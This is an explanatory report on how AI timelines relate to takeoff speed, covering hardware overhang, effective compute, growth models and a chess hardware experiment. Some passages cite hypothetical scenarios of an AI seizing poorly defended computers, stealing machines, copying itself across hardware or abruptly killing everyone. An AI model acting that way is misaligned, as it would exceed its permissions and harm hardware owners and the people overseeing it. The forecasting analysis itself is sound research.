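# Whether short AI timelines imply a slower or a faster takeoff

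## What timelines and takeoff measure, and how one can bear on the other

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Timelines are forecasts of when AGI will arrive, and someone who expects it soon has short timelines. Takeoff is the transition from AI of limited usefulness to AGI, or from AGI to superintelligence, which is AI far better than people at nearly every cognitive task. The less calendar time the transition takes, the faster the takeoff. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, defines takeoff more loosely as AI's transition from a minor influence on the world to the dominant one.

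Forecasters have argued since 2008 about how AI timelines and takeoff speed are connected. Some argue that an early AGI would take off slowly because less spare hardware would have accumulated by then. Yet many of the people who expect AGI soonest also expect the fastest takeoff. Forecasts of both timelines and takeoff speed depend on the milestones that people choose.

The effect on timelines can be very large. A 2023 survey of AI academics, cited in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans in every possible task, and 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. A newcomer might take those for the same event. For this reason, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, has largely stopped using the word AGI in its technical work and forecasts narrower milestones. METR,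 an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, also forecasts narrower milestones in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). In such forecasts, timelines run until an AI has automated coding or outperforms human AI researchers, and takeoff covers everything from an AI that outperforms those researchers to superintelligence and beyond.

### Four measures of takeoff

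The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), measures takeoff from when a machine reaches human level to when superintelligence arrives. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, he calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. A takeoff of a few weeks falls in none of these bands. Much of the current debate is about whether takeoff will last under a year or several years, and both count as moderate in Bostrom's scheme.

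*Takeoff speeds* (2018), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, uses economic growth instead. It calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%; at 3% a year, doubling takes more than two decades. AI Impacts quotes a companion prediction that an eight-year doubling will come before a two-year one. Christiano's test determines whether takeoff is slow, but doesn't measure how long it lasts. It also partly measures whether change is gradual or sudden, which is a separate question, because a four-year doubling would require very useful AI to exist before the most powerful kind.

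Economic output can be a poor measure of what AI is doing. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* splits the economy into a part that AI drives and the rest, and points out that the AI part may hardly show in the total until it is about to take over. In an invented example, AI accounts for 0.1% of world output and grows fivefold every year, while the rest grows by 3%. Starting from 100, total output over the next five years goes to 103, 108, 122, 175 and 428. AI's part grows at a constant rate throughout, but total output more than doubles in the fifth year without having doubled over the previous four, so the takeoff counts as fast by Christiano's test.

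Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of fast takeoff, is blunter. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he says he expects economic growth of about 5% a year until a superintelligence abruptly kills everyone. He agrees that this counts as fast under the test, but he objects that describing takeoff by growth rates makes his view sound like a quicker version of Christiano's, when he thinks the event may never show up in economic growth.

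In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson measures takeoff from an earlier point, well before AGI. He counts the years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100% of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that adopting the AI would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised it. Automating a task also requires AI capable of doing it and enough computing power to run as many copies as would replace the people who do it now.

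Davidson admits that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting point. One isolated success, such as automated driving, could meet a 5% threshold, while AI might already have transformed the economy by the time it reached 50%. World output is about $100 trillion a year, and around half of it pays for human labour, so 20% of that labour is worth about $10 trillion a year. The measure counts what AI could do if organisations adopted it wherever it was profitable, so slow adoption does not affect it as it does output figures. However, the share of tasks AI could perform is hard to observe.

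Even estimates from one group can measure takeoff to different endpoints, so a figure means little unless its endpoint is given. The AI Futures Project starts with a software milestone, the Automated Coder, which is an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build AGI. A later milestone, top-human-expert-dominating AI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a higher bar than AGI in the sense used here. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) treats the period between these two milestones as takeoff and reports the group's estimate that it would last 1.5 years at full speed. The group's own forecasts of December 2025 extend to a superintelligence whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, gave a 30% chance that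 this longer period would last less than a year and a 60% chance that it would last less than three.

Suppose AI becomes able to automate a fifth of cognitive tasks at the start of 2030 and all coding at the start of 2031. AGI comes at the start of 2033, AI that dominates top experts six months later, and superintelligence at the start of 2034. For this one history, Davidson's measure gives a takeoff of three years, the AI Futures Project's gives two and a half, and Bostrom's gives one. If regulation and habit keep the new systems out of most workplaces until 2033 and output then doubles within a year, takeoff is fast by Christiano's test.

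The choice of milestone can by itself create a correlation between short timelines and slow takeoff. Suppose a forecaster expects superintelligence in 2034. If she decides to count as AGI a system she expects in 2029 instead of one she expects in 2033, her timeline becomes four years shorter and her takeoff four years longer, though her predictions haven't changed. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, suspects that something like this happens in practice. She writes on Planned Obsolescence that people who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to mean a milder sort of AGI, and that this exaggerates how long they think takeoff will last. A correlation between short timelines and slow takeoff therefore deserves attention only if everyone in the sample has the same milestones in mind.

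### Effective compute

Most arguments that connect the two forecasts depend on compute, meaning the chips that developers use to train and run AI and the calculations done on them. Gan describes a frontier AI company as dividing its compute among three competing uses: serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer.

Chips are only part of the story, because better algorithms get more out of each calculation. Davidson therefore works with effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Say a company spends four times as much on its largest training run as it did before, on chips that do 2.5 times as many calculations per dollar, with algorithms ten times as efficient:

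4 × 2.5 × 10 = 100

Physical compute has grown by a factor of 10 and effective compute by a factor of 100. Forecasters usually count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), each a factor of ten, so effective compute has gained two OOMs, one from spending and hardware and one from algorithms. Because OOMs add, it is easy to see how much each source contributed.

The same unit lets forecasters put a figure on AGI difficulty, meaning how much research and compute AGI requires, regardless of when people supply them. Davidson assumes that some very large and very uncertain amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms, and that later algorithms only reduce the amount needed. This excludes the possibility that AGI needs an idea that no amount of compute could replace with 2020 algorithms, and it does not treat data as a separate input. But it makes takeoff time simple to calculate,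 as roughly the distance in effective compute between the starting and final milestones divided by the average speed at which developers cover it. For example, covering four OOMs at half an OOM a year takes eight years.

### Three kinds of room for a jump

That calculation assumes a steady pace. Takeoff can be much shorter if developers can raise effective compute quickly, and the literature discusses three ways they might do so.

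A hardware overhang is spare hardware, beyond what AGI needs, that already exists when AGI arrives and that its owners can switch to AGI at once. If the first AGI needs ten thousand chips and the world has ten million suitable ones, the overhang is a factor of 1,000. Developers could run a thousand times as many copies, or train a much larger successor, as soon as they obtained the chips, without waiting for new factories.

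Spending headroom is how far spending on AI compute, or AI's share of the world's chips, can still rise quickly. If the largest training run uses 1% of the world's AI chips, its share can grow a hundredfold, or two OOMs. If it already uses half, its share can only double, which is about 0.3 OOMs, and after that the run can grow no faster than the world's stock of chips. In the eight-year example above, if a developer gained two of the four OOMs in one year by taking a larger share, it would cover the other two at the old pace, and takeoff would last five years. Spending headroom overlaps with the hardware overhang, so adding the two could count chips now doing other work twice. The overhang is the stock of chips left over when AGI arrives, whereas developers can use up spending headroom before then. Spending headroom also includes money for chips that nobody has made yet.

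Algorithmic headroom is how much more efficient algorithms can still become after the first AGI. The first AGI may use more computation than it needs. If better methods could do the same job with a hundredth of the calculations, finding them would raise effective compute by two OOMs on the chips already installed.

Bostrom has a compact way of putting what these have in common. He writes the rate at which a machine's intelligence grows as a fraction:

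rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people and machines put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If optimization power doubles and recalcitrance halves, the system improves four times as fast. Recalcitrance stays low as long as there is room of any of the three kinds. Bostrom gives the example of a project that might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware.

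There may not be much room left for improvement when a project reaches human level. One participant in the discussion below *Superintelligence 6* finds it odd to imagine a project getting there on very little hardware when more is cheap and useful, because its developers would surely have bought more already. They would also have made any other easy gain that doesn't take a human-level AI to exploit. How much room remains when AGI arrives therefore depends on how it was developed, which is why the date of arrival matters.

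### What an early arrival would do, and what it would tell us

"Do short timelines imply a slower takeoff?" can be a question about causation or about evidence. The causal question is how an earlier arrival of AGI would affect takeoff, with the difficulty of AGI held fixed. The evidential question is what someone who learns that AGI is near should conclude about takeoff. The two questions can have opposite answers.

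A marathon shows how a faster first half can cause a slower second half and still be evidence that the second half will be fast. At her own pace, a strong runner takes 1 hour 40 minutes for each half. If her coach pushes her to reach halfway in 1:30, she tires and takes 1:50 for the rest. A weaker runner takes 2:10 for each half at his own pace, but if pushed to reach halfway in 2:00, he takes 2:30 for the rest. A spectator at the halfway mark who has never seen either of them run should still expect a fast second half from someone who passes at 1:30, because only the strong runner gets there that early, and even her tired 1:50 is faster than the weaker runner's best.

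The first half of the race stands for the wait until AGI, the second half for takeoff, and the runner's strength for how easy AGI is to build. The coach knows the runner and wants to know what a push will do. The spectator does not know the runner, and the time at halfway is a clue. In symbols, let *A* be the arrival date, *T* the length of takeoff and *d* the difficulty of AGI. The takeoff that a forecaster should expect, given the date, is an average over the difficulties that AGI might turn out to have:

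E[*T* | *A*] = Σ E[*T* | *A*, *d*] × P(*d* | *A*)

An earlier date can change the first factor, the takeoff to expect at each level of difficulty. The coach needs to consider only this factor, provided nothing else that affects takeoff varies with the date. An earlier date also changes the second factor, the probability of each level of difficulty, because an early AGI is more likely to have been an easy one. The spectator has to consider both factors. How much the second factor changes depends on why AGI came early. A spectator who hears that the coach has been driving the runner hard should infer less from 1:30 on the clock.

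Writers on AI ask whether the timing of AGI affects the speed of takeoff and whether beliefs about one should inform beliefs about the other, often without saying which question they mean. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, so the world should be willing to give up some time before takeoff to gain more during it. This advice works only if reaching AGI early causes a slower takeoff; a tendency for the two to occur together would not be enough. Cotra's remark on Planned Obsolescence that people who expect a slower takeoff should probably also expect a later AGI is about which beliefs fit together, not a reason to build AGI sooner.

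In the AI Futures Project's model, shorter timelines tend to go with faster takeoff, partly because some of the same assumptions speed up AI research both before and after the Automated Coder. The simulated futures with short timelines are mostly those in which AI research is easy to speed up, so a short timeline is evidence of a fast takeoff rather than a cause of it. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, is not sure that the correlation is right. Part of him thinks that a late AGI should take off extremely fast, because vast amounts of compute will have accumulated by then and because the first methods to succeed will use compute inefficiently. The accumulation of compute is an effect of the delay itself, and it could make a later takeoff faster at every level of difficulty even if the model's correlation also held.

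## Why a later AGI might jump further: the hardware overhang argument, 2008 to 2020

Computing power may pile up while researchers look for the right software, and then become useful all at once. This idea was already part of a 2008 blog debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2013) later published as a book. Hanson expected AI to transform the world gradually, as farming and industry had. Yudkowsky expected the transition to take between a few hours and a few years, depending on where one starts counting, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

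*Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky 2008) gives spare hardware as one of several reasons to expect a fast takeoff. It imagines an AI that runs on a thousand processors and improves itself so slowly that the changes it has already planned will take another fifty years. The AI then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents computing power legally. Yudkowsky supposes that 10,000 times as much computing might make it improve only ten times as fast, but that would still cut the fifty years to five, and every later improvement to the code would run on 10,000 times as much hardware. He compares this to a pile of uranium, in which the same reactions die out or run away depending on how much uranium there is. He doesn't think more hardware can make up for a bad design, however. Cyc, a long-running project to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, would not frighten him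 even on a computer the size of the Moon.

Yudkowsky also thought that computers were already fast enough. Processors in 2008 ran at about two billion cycles a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second. That ratio of 20 million to one overstates the processor's advantage, because billions of neurons work at the same time. But Yudkowsky suspected that most of this parallel activity only makes up for how slow neurons are. A commenter replied that it does useful computation, like the parallel processors in a graphics chip. If Yudkowsky was right, only the theory of how to build AI was missing, and "getting AI right could produce a huge, discontinuous jolt".

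He was arguing that takeoff would be fast, whenever it came. Two years later, other writers turned the idea into a claim about dates.

### Early and soft, or late and sharp

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman, who had written guest posts for the 2008 debate, and Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, examined a popular argument for expecting human-level AI before 2060. Several well-known computer scientists had offered versions of this argument, which held that processing power exceeding the human brain's would become cheap within a few decades and that someone would write the software within another twenty years. Shulman and Sandberg looked closely at the claim that cheap hardware soon leads to the right software.

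In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg (2010) noted that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. Better hardware had helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, but better software often brought bigger jumps. He suspected that AI lacked rare ideas that have to come one after another. Ten thousand people working for one year probably can't do what a thousand people do in ten, because researchers need the results of one experiment before they can design the next.

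If hardware is the last thing missing, researchers build AGI as soon as they can afford a big enough machine. The first AGI fills that machine, and its owners must wait for more hardware before they can run many copies. If software is the last thing missing, hardware keeps improving past the level AGI needs. When someone works out the program, the available hardware can immediately run many copies of it, or faster or larger versions. Sandberg concludes that optimists about software should expect an early takeoff that begins at the pace of hardware progress, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one.

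To see how much a delay could matter, take again the AGI that needs ten thousand chips in a world that has ten million, enough for 1,000 copies on the first day. Now suppose that the software arrives ten years later and that the world's stock of computing power doubles every two years. The stock will have doubled five times:

2⁵ = 32

The world then has the equivalent of 320 million of the original chips, enough for 32,000 copies on the first day. A twenty-year delay would multiply the number of copies by 1,024.

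A world that had the software from the start would also have enough hardware to run 32,000 copies by year ten, even if the AGIs did nothing to speed up chip production, so the delay does not create extra AGIs. It only removes the decade in which their number would have grown from 1,000 to 32,000, when people could have observed a smaller population and prepared for a larger one.

Sandberg presents his conclusion as advice about which beliefs fit together, but delay can also cause a hardware overhang. If researchers lost ten years and AGI were no harder to build than before, hardware would still accumulate as long as people kept buying computers for other purposes. A late arrival is also evidence of an overhang if the only uncertainty is about software, because it then means that software held AGI back.

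The argument fails if AGI is late because hardware was inadequate. Sandberg finds it hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth, but he also finds it plausible that processors as powerful as the human brain will be cheap by about 2040. AGI might need a thousand times more computing power than brain-based estimates suggest, or chips might stop getting cheaper. In either case, the first AGI could arrive decades late and still use all the capacity of the largest computer anyone could afford. A late arrival therefore suggests an overhang only if there is reason to think software was the bottleneck.

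Sandberg worried that a late, sharp takeoff would leave little time to make AI docile and would give developers a reason to cut corners on safety to be first. He considered trying to remove the software bottleneck sooner, but assumed someone would already have done so if it were easy. He also considered speeding up brain emulation (copying a human brain into software) so that it would arrive while hardware was still scarce. But if the neuroscience took too long, a hardware surplus would build up for emulations too.

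### Bostrom's ratio, with an overhang in it

Other writers soon made the argument part of the standard case for a fast takeoff. Salamon (2011) listed the speed at which software can run among four reasons to expect rapid progress after the first human-level AI. She thought it especially important if software was the bottleneck, and believed most AI researchers suspected it was. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) described a "computing overhang" that would build up if the algorithms for general intelligence were very difficult. AIs could then copy themselves across the available hardware until they outnumbered people, and might think thousands or millions of times faster.

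Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published the same year, expresses the rate of improvement in an AI's intelligence as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Spare hardware lowers recalcitrance. It also raises optimization power, because additional copies of the AI can do AI research.

Suppose that 1,000 people work on improving AGI and that each copy of the AGI does as much research as one person. If AGI arrives early, 1,000 copies join them and optimization power is 2,000. If it arrives ten years later, 32,000 copies join them and optimization power is 33,000. If recalcitrance is the same in both cases, the later AGI at first improves 16.5 times as fast. Bostrom also describes a "crossover", beyond which the system itself does most of the work of improving it. The early copies do half of that work, so they are just reaching the crossover, while the later copies do 97% of it on their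 first day and are already well past the crossover.

But 16.5 is a generous figure. Researchers will have spent the extra ten years making the easier improvements, so those that remain may be harder. The calculation also assumes that 32,000 copies make 32 times as much progress as 1,000, and Sandberg doubted that progress scales this way with people. If a shortage of ideas that must come in sequence held AI back for decades, the copies could run into the same shortage. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2008, when he wrote that only a foolish boss thinks ten programmers with a year's experience can replace one with ten years'. He expected more from giving the hardware to a single larger mind. Copies that think faster could also get through a sequence of ideas sooner, but the writer Kevin Kelly, whose criticism *Superintelligence 6* mentions, expects slower processes, such as experiments that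 take a month, to hold up progress anyway.

Bostrom also had reasons besides hardware. He thought that an AI able to read the whole internet quickly could become much better very fast, and that one last insight might complete a system whose other parts were ready. He expected money and talent to flow into the field once AI reached human level, and concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. A participant in the reading group found this case weak, partly because the owners of the world's chips can switch them to AGI only once. After that, AI can grow only as fast as better software and new chips allow, so an overhang could start a takeoff abruptly without carrying it to superintelligence.

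### Would someone have built a worse AGI earlier?

The doubt about whether developers would leave cheap hardware unused applies to the ten-year wait too. If AGI is enormously valuable, they have a strong reason to run inefficient software on more machines rather than wait for better software.

Suppose researchers take until year ten to find the efficient program, which needs ten thousand chips, but could find a clumsier program for AGI by year four that needs a million. By year four the stock has doubled twice, to the equivalent of 40 million chips, so the world can run 40 copies of the clumsy AGI, a far smaller start than 32,000. If researchers still don't find the efficient program until year ten, the number of copies then jumps from 320 to 32,000. That hundredfold jump is still large, but people will have lived with AGI for six years by then, and the AGIs might well help to find the better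 program sooner and in smaller steps.

According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano's general view is that anyone who can build an impressive thing could probably have built a slightly less impressive one a little earlier. AI companies want useful products, so if a trivial change would make one ten times better, they will make that change. The summary's example of an exception is a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to have a sales department, then opens one and goes from almost no sales to millions overnight. A company that cares about profit doesn't miss such an easy gain for long.

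Yudkowsky replies that some inventions have no weaker working version. The Wright brothers built the first aeroplane that could fly, rather than quadrupling the wingspan of an earlier, failed one. The Hiroshima bomb was likewise a new kind of bomb, not a bigger version of an ordinary one. If AGI depends on a conceptual breakthrough of this kind, no number of chips can make up for the missing idea, and hardware will keep accumulating until somebody has it.

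The overhang argument could survive if the right algorithm has so little in common with scaled-up machine learning that it doesn't work at all until it suddenly does. One participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* considered this possibility, but pointed out that the sudden jump would then need its own explanation, which the overhang could not provide. Spare hardware would make a breakthrough more consequential, but not more likely. The same participant suggested that a human-level AI might earn or steal machines that its makers could never have bought. That would matter to a small team, but hardly to a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which could have bought the machines already.

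The two sides disagree about how far hardware can substitute for better ideas. If developers can trade one for the other, they will use up most of an overhang before they reach AGI. But if AGI requires an idea that no amount of hardware can replace, each year of delay in finding it makes the jump larger.

### Kasparov's equal on a 1994 desktop computer

Chess is one of the few fields in which anyone has measured how much newer software improves performance on old hardware. The IBM supercomputer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had 30 processors and 480 specialised chess chips, but its algorithms were simple by today's standards. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke tried to find how slow a computer could be and still match Kasparov when running a modern chess program.

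He used Stockfish 8, one of the strongest classical chess programs, which search through possible moves without a neural network. He simulated 10,000 matches between it and opponents that included slower versions of itself and a series of older programs. To imitate a slower machine, he limited how many positions Stockfish could examine in a game. He then used old benchmarks to convert those limits into millions of instructions per second (MIPS), and the MIPS into the year such a machine was on sale. The date may be off by up to two years, and he puts the error in computing power at perhaps 20% and certainly below 50%.

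Chess players' strength is measured in Elo points, which depend on their results against rated opponents. Kasparov's rating was about 2850. Stockfish 8 scored around 3400 at about 100,000 MIPS and fell to Kasparov's level only at 68 MIPS, roughly 1,500 times less computing power. A 486 desktop computer from 1994 ran at 70 MIPS. According to Hippke's follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Stockfish would still have scored about 3000 on an ordinary PC from 1997. He estimates that the gain from modern software is equivalent to at most slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or two to three OOMs of compute.

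Nobody had Stockfish in 1994, so nobody could have used the 486's spare ability then. In this report's terms, Hippke measured algorithmic headroom, the gains still to come after a program first beat the champion. Chess would have had a real hardware overhang if programs had been very weak until 2019 and Stockfish had then suddenly appeared. In that case, a single machine with 100,000 MIPS could have played about 1,500 games at once at Kasparov's level, if it had enough memory.

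The history of computer chess fits the objection better. Deep Blue came before more efficient programs because IBM made up for simple algorithms with a great deal of hardware. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that programs took about 49 years to go from human beginner to superhuman play, and another 11 to reach the best performance at the time of writing. Software and hardware improved together, without a sudden jump. But chess may be unusually favourable to gradual progress, because a program that examines more positions plays better even without new ideas. A stronger chess program is also no better at writing chess programs, whereas an AGI might be very good at improving AI.

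The experiment gives a minimum for what old machines could have done, since a better program than Stockfish 8 may yet appear. Hippke guesses that the total gain will stay below three orders of magnitude, because a very slow computer limits what any algorithm can do. But his method may overstate what the oldest machines could do, because he reduced the speed but not the memory.

Neural networks, on which most AI now depends, don't adapt to old hardware as well as conventional programs do. Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network program, needed about twice as much computing power as the conventional Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000, and large networks may not run on older machines at all. If AGI needs specialised chips with a lot of memory, most of the world's computers won't count towards the overhang, and the AGI's owners will have to wait for factories to make more of those chips.

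On the other hand, Hippke notes that neural networks take orders of magnitude more compute to create than to run, so a surplus of compute can appear even when hardware was the last bottleneck. If training an AGI takes a whole computing cluster and running one copy takes a ten-thousandth of it, the developers can start 10,000 copies the day training ends, whether that is in 2030 or 2050.

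## Why gradual progress brings AGI sooner, 2018 to 2022

The overhang argument uses the date of AGI to predict the kind of takeoff. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano instead starts from the kind of takeoff and considers what the world would look like before it. He thinks the main disagreement is about the years before superintelligence, since both sides expect very fast progress afterwards. If takeoff is sudden, AGI arrives in a world much like 2018's, because earlier systems have done little. If takeoff is gradual, weaker systems have already transformed the world by the time AGI arrives. Christiano concludes that a slow takeoff, by which he means a gradual one, gives AI "a larger impact on the world, sooner".

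Christiano reaches this conclusion partly because he thinks someone will build a slightly worse AGI first, and that it would be almost as useful. He therefore expects AI that could raise economic growth to 50% a year to come before AI that could raise it to 100%, probably by years rather than months or decades.

Large effects before AGI bring AGI sooner only if the useful systems speed up the research that leads to it. Suppose a company sells an AI that helps programmers. The revenue pays for chips and researchers and attracts more investment. The company's engineers also use the product, so they finish the next version sooner, and that version is more useful and earns more.

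*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the research part of this loop with Codex, OpenAI's coding AI. In its example, Codex does 1% of the work of creating a new AI, and later systems do 2%, 5% or 50%. If people keep doing as much as before, an AI that does 1% of the work makes research about 1% faster, and one that does half makes it twice as fast. In his 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano imagined AI doubling the speed of the whole field, then doubling it again six months later, and again three months after that. He also expected annual spending on AI research to grow from roughly $10 billion to trillions.

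Say AGI needs 100 units of research and people complete 10 units a year. Without help from AI, they take 10 years. Now suppose that AI becomes useful enough to double the pace once 40 units are done. The first 40 units take four years and the other 60 take three:

40/10 + 60/20 = 7 years

Gradual progress brings AGI three years sooner, in year seven instead of year ten. It also lengthens takeoff, if takeoff is measured from the first very useful AI to AGI. In the gradual case, takeoff lasts three years, starting in year four. In the sudden case it takes no time, because nothing very useful exists before AGI. With the difficulty of AGI held fixed, the shorter timeline goes with the slower takeoff.

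### A differential equation for gradual and sudden takeoff

In *Modelling continuous progress*, SDM (2020), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, puts this idea into an equation. SDM starts with Bostrom's formula, in which the rate of improvement in intelligence is optimization power divided by recalcitrance. SDM uses computing speed as a stand-in for intelligence, *I*, and notes that it has grown exponentially under roughly constant effort. That fits the formula if recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence, so that the rate of improvement is the outside effort, *c*, multiplied by *I*. Once an AI can put all its intelligence into improving itself, the effort becomes *c* + *I*.

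Bostrom's version switches from the first formula to the second at the moment AGI arrives. SDM replaced the switch with a fraction, *f*, which is the share of its intelligence that the AI can use to improve itself:

d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *f*(*I*) × *I*) × *I*

The fraction rises from near 0 to near 1 along an S-shaped curve and passes one half when intelligence reaches the AGI level. The parameter *d* sets how steep the curve is. If *d* is infinite, the AI contributes nothing before AGI and everything afterwards, which is Bostrom's case. If *d* is small, the AI starts to help much earlier.

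With gradual progress (*d* = 0.5), *Modelling Continuous Progress* reports AGI at *t* = 1.5. With a sudden jump, AGI comes only after *t* = 2. Both dates follow from an outside effort of 1, a starting intelligence of 0.5 and an AGI level of 4. In the sudden case, intelligence has to grow eightfold without help from AI, which takes ln 8, or about 2.08. In the gradual case, AI adds 0.07 to the outside effort at first, 0.54 by the time intelligence reaches 2, and 2 by the time it reaches 4, so AI supplies two-thirds of the total effort when AGI arrives.

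SDM also included a strength setting, *s*, which multiplies the AI's contribution. The equation lets intelligence grow without limit in a finite time, so it gives a length for takeoff after AGI as well as a date for AGI. If one unit of time is ten years, an arbitrary choice that makes the results easier to read, the equation gives these figures:

| How the AI's help arrives | Strength | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to unlimited growth |
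|---|---|---|---|
| Suddenly | 1 | 20.8 | 2.2 |
| Gradually | 1 | 14.9 | 2.7 |
| Suddenly | 2 | 20.8 | 1.2 |
| Gradually | 2 | 12.2 | 1.4 |

At both strengths, gradual help from AI brings AGI forward by years and makes the takeoff after it slightly longer. The earlier arrival matches Christiano's claim. Doubling the strength of gradual help, however, brings AGI 2.7 years sooner and makes the takeoff about half as long, because the same feedback works before and after AGI. Even in this small model, whether a short timeline goes with a slow takeoff depends on whether AGI came sooner because the help was more gradual or because it was stronger.

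The model's user chooses four inputs: the AGI level, the starting intelligence, the outside effort and the steepness of the curve. The first two determine the distance to AGI, which SDM kept the same in the gradual and sudden cases. The result depends heavily on that choice. If the jump came at an intelligence of 2 instead of 4, the sudden AGI would arrive after 13.9 years, a year before the gradual one at strength 1. The model therefore shows the effect of gradual help for an assumed distance to AGI but does not estimate that distance.

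Gradual help from AI also doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff by Christiano's economic test. To get one, SDM raised the strength to 5, started intelligence at 1 and put AGI at 3. SDM then treated intelligence as economic output, an assumption SDM calls irresponsible, and scaled the model so that output doubles about every 23 years without AI's help. In the most gradual case, output doubles in nine years, then in four, then in about one. In the sudden case, it doubles twice at the old 23-year pace, then once in about a year.

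Equations like this one also leave out how long each round of improvement takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that explosive progress would probably end once the rounds can't get any shorter, which makes unlimited growth less likely. This is a reason to trust the table's last column less than the AGI dates, which don't depend on what happens after AGI.

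### Equal areas under two curves

*For every choice of AGI difficulty, conditioning on gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* (2022) lists three ways in which useful AI systems bring AGI forward. They speed up AI research directly, they attract money, talent and compute, and they take over other jobs, which frees people to work on AI. The post also proposes replacing the terms "slow" and "fast" with "gradual" and "sudden".

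The post also includes a way to picture this, credited to Rob Kirk. In each case, the pace of AI research is a curve over time that ends when AGI arrives. The area under the curve is the total research done, which is the same in both cases if AGI is equally difficult. In the example with 100 units, the sudden case is a rectangle 10 units high and 10 years wide. The gradual case is 10 units high for 4 years, then 20 units high for 3 years. The sudden curve stays at 10 units, so it takes longer to cover the same area.

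The picture works only if height measures the pace of research. On a graph of AI capability, the area under the curve measures total research progress only if research speeds up in proportion to capability, and the post presents the comparison as a loose one. The picture also assumes that twice as much effort produces twice as much progress. Sandberg's doubts about ideas that have to come one after another apply to this assumption. If doubling the effort speeds up progress by only half, the last 60 units take four years instead of three, and AGI comes in year eight, which is still earlier than it would come without gradual progress.

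People can consistently expect both a gradual takeoff and a late AGI. According to *For every choice of AGI difficulty*, they probably think that each improvement in AI is hard to make, which would delay AGI and also make progress gradual. Others may expect a sudden takeoff soon because they think explosive growth requires little capability, so AI could reach that threshold before anyone had made much use of it. These two groups disagree about how difficult AGI is, so the claim that gradual progress brings AGI sooner doesn't apply to a comparison between them.

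### What has to stay the same

Yudkowsky had objected to Christiano's phrasing in the 2021 discussion. He called it disingenuous to say that a slow takeoff means a larger impact sooner, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects at a later date. The effects come earlier only relative to when superintelligence becomes reachable, and that date depends on what one believes about how intelligence scales. In the graph Yudkowsky considers correct, the slow curve starts to rise a little before the fast one peaks, and reaches its own peak later. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* instead describes a graph in which the slow curve is higher at every point.

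Both graphs can be right, because Yudkowsky is comparing what two people believe, while Christiano is comparing two paths to an equally difficult AGI. Suppose Yudkowsky thinks AGI is 30 units of research away and will come suddenly, while Christiano thinks it is 100 units away and will come gradually. At the paces used above, Yudkowsky expects AGI in three years and Christiano in seven. The complaint is a fair criticism of the slogan, since most readers will take "sooner" to refer to the calendar. It doesn't refute the loop, though a sudden takeoff may itself be a sign that AGI is close.

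The 2022 post was originally titled "Gradual take-off implies shorter timelines". Its author added the condition about difficulty after a commenter called that title very misleading. The commenter also disliked the phrase "all else being equal", because worlds with gradual and sudden takeoffs differ in many ways and it isn't obvious what to hold constant. The commenter listed three candidates: total research effort, human research effort, and the rules people use to allocate resources.

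The candidates lead to different answers in the 100-unit example. Suppose half of the extra pace after unit 40 comes from AI doing research and half from researchers and chips funded by new investment.

- If total effort stays at 10 units a year, any work that AI does replaces work by people, and AGI takes 10 years either way.
- If human effort stays at 10 units a year, AI adds 5, and AGI takes 8 years.
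- If investors follow the same rules in both worlds, they put in more money when AI becomes profitable, and AGI takes 7 years.

The claim that gradual progress brings AGI sooner requires that research effort be able to rise, because the extra effort is supposed to make AGI arrive earlier.

Another commenter reversed the result by holding a different date fixed. If we assume that AGI would otherwise come in the same year in both worlds, help from early systems brings it sooner in the gradual world. The commenter instead assumed that a system half as difficult as AGI would come in the same year in both, say year 20. In the sudden world, AGI follows at once, in year 20. In the gradual world, it would follow in year 30 without help from early systems. That help moves the half-way system forward to year 10 and AGI from year 30 to year 25, which is still five years later than in the sudden world.

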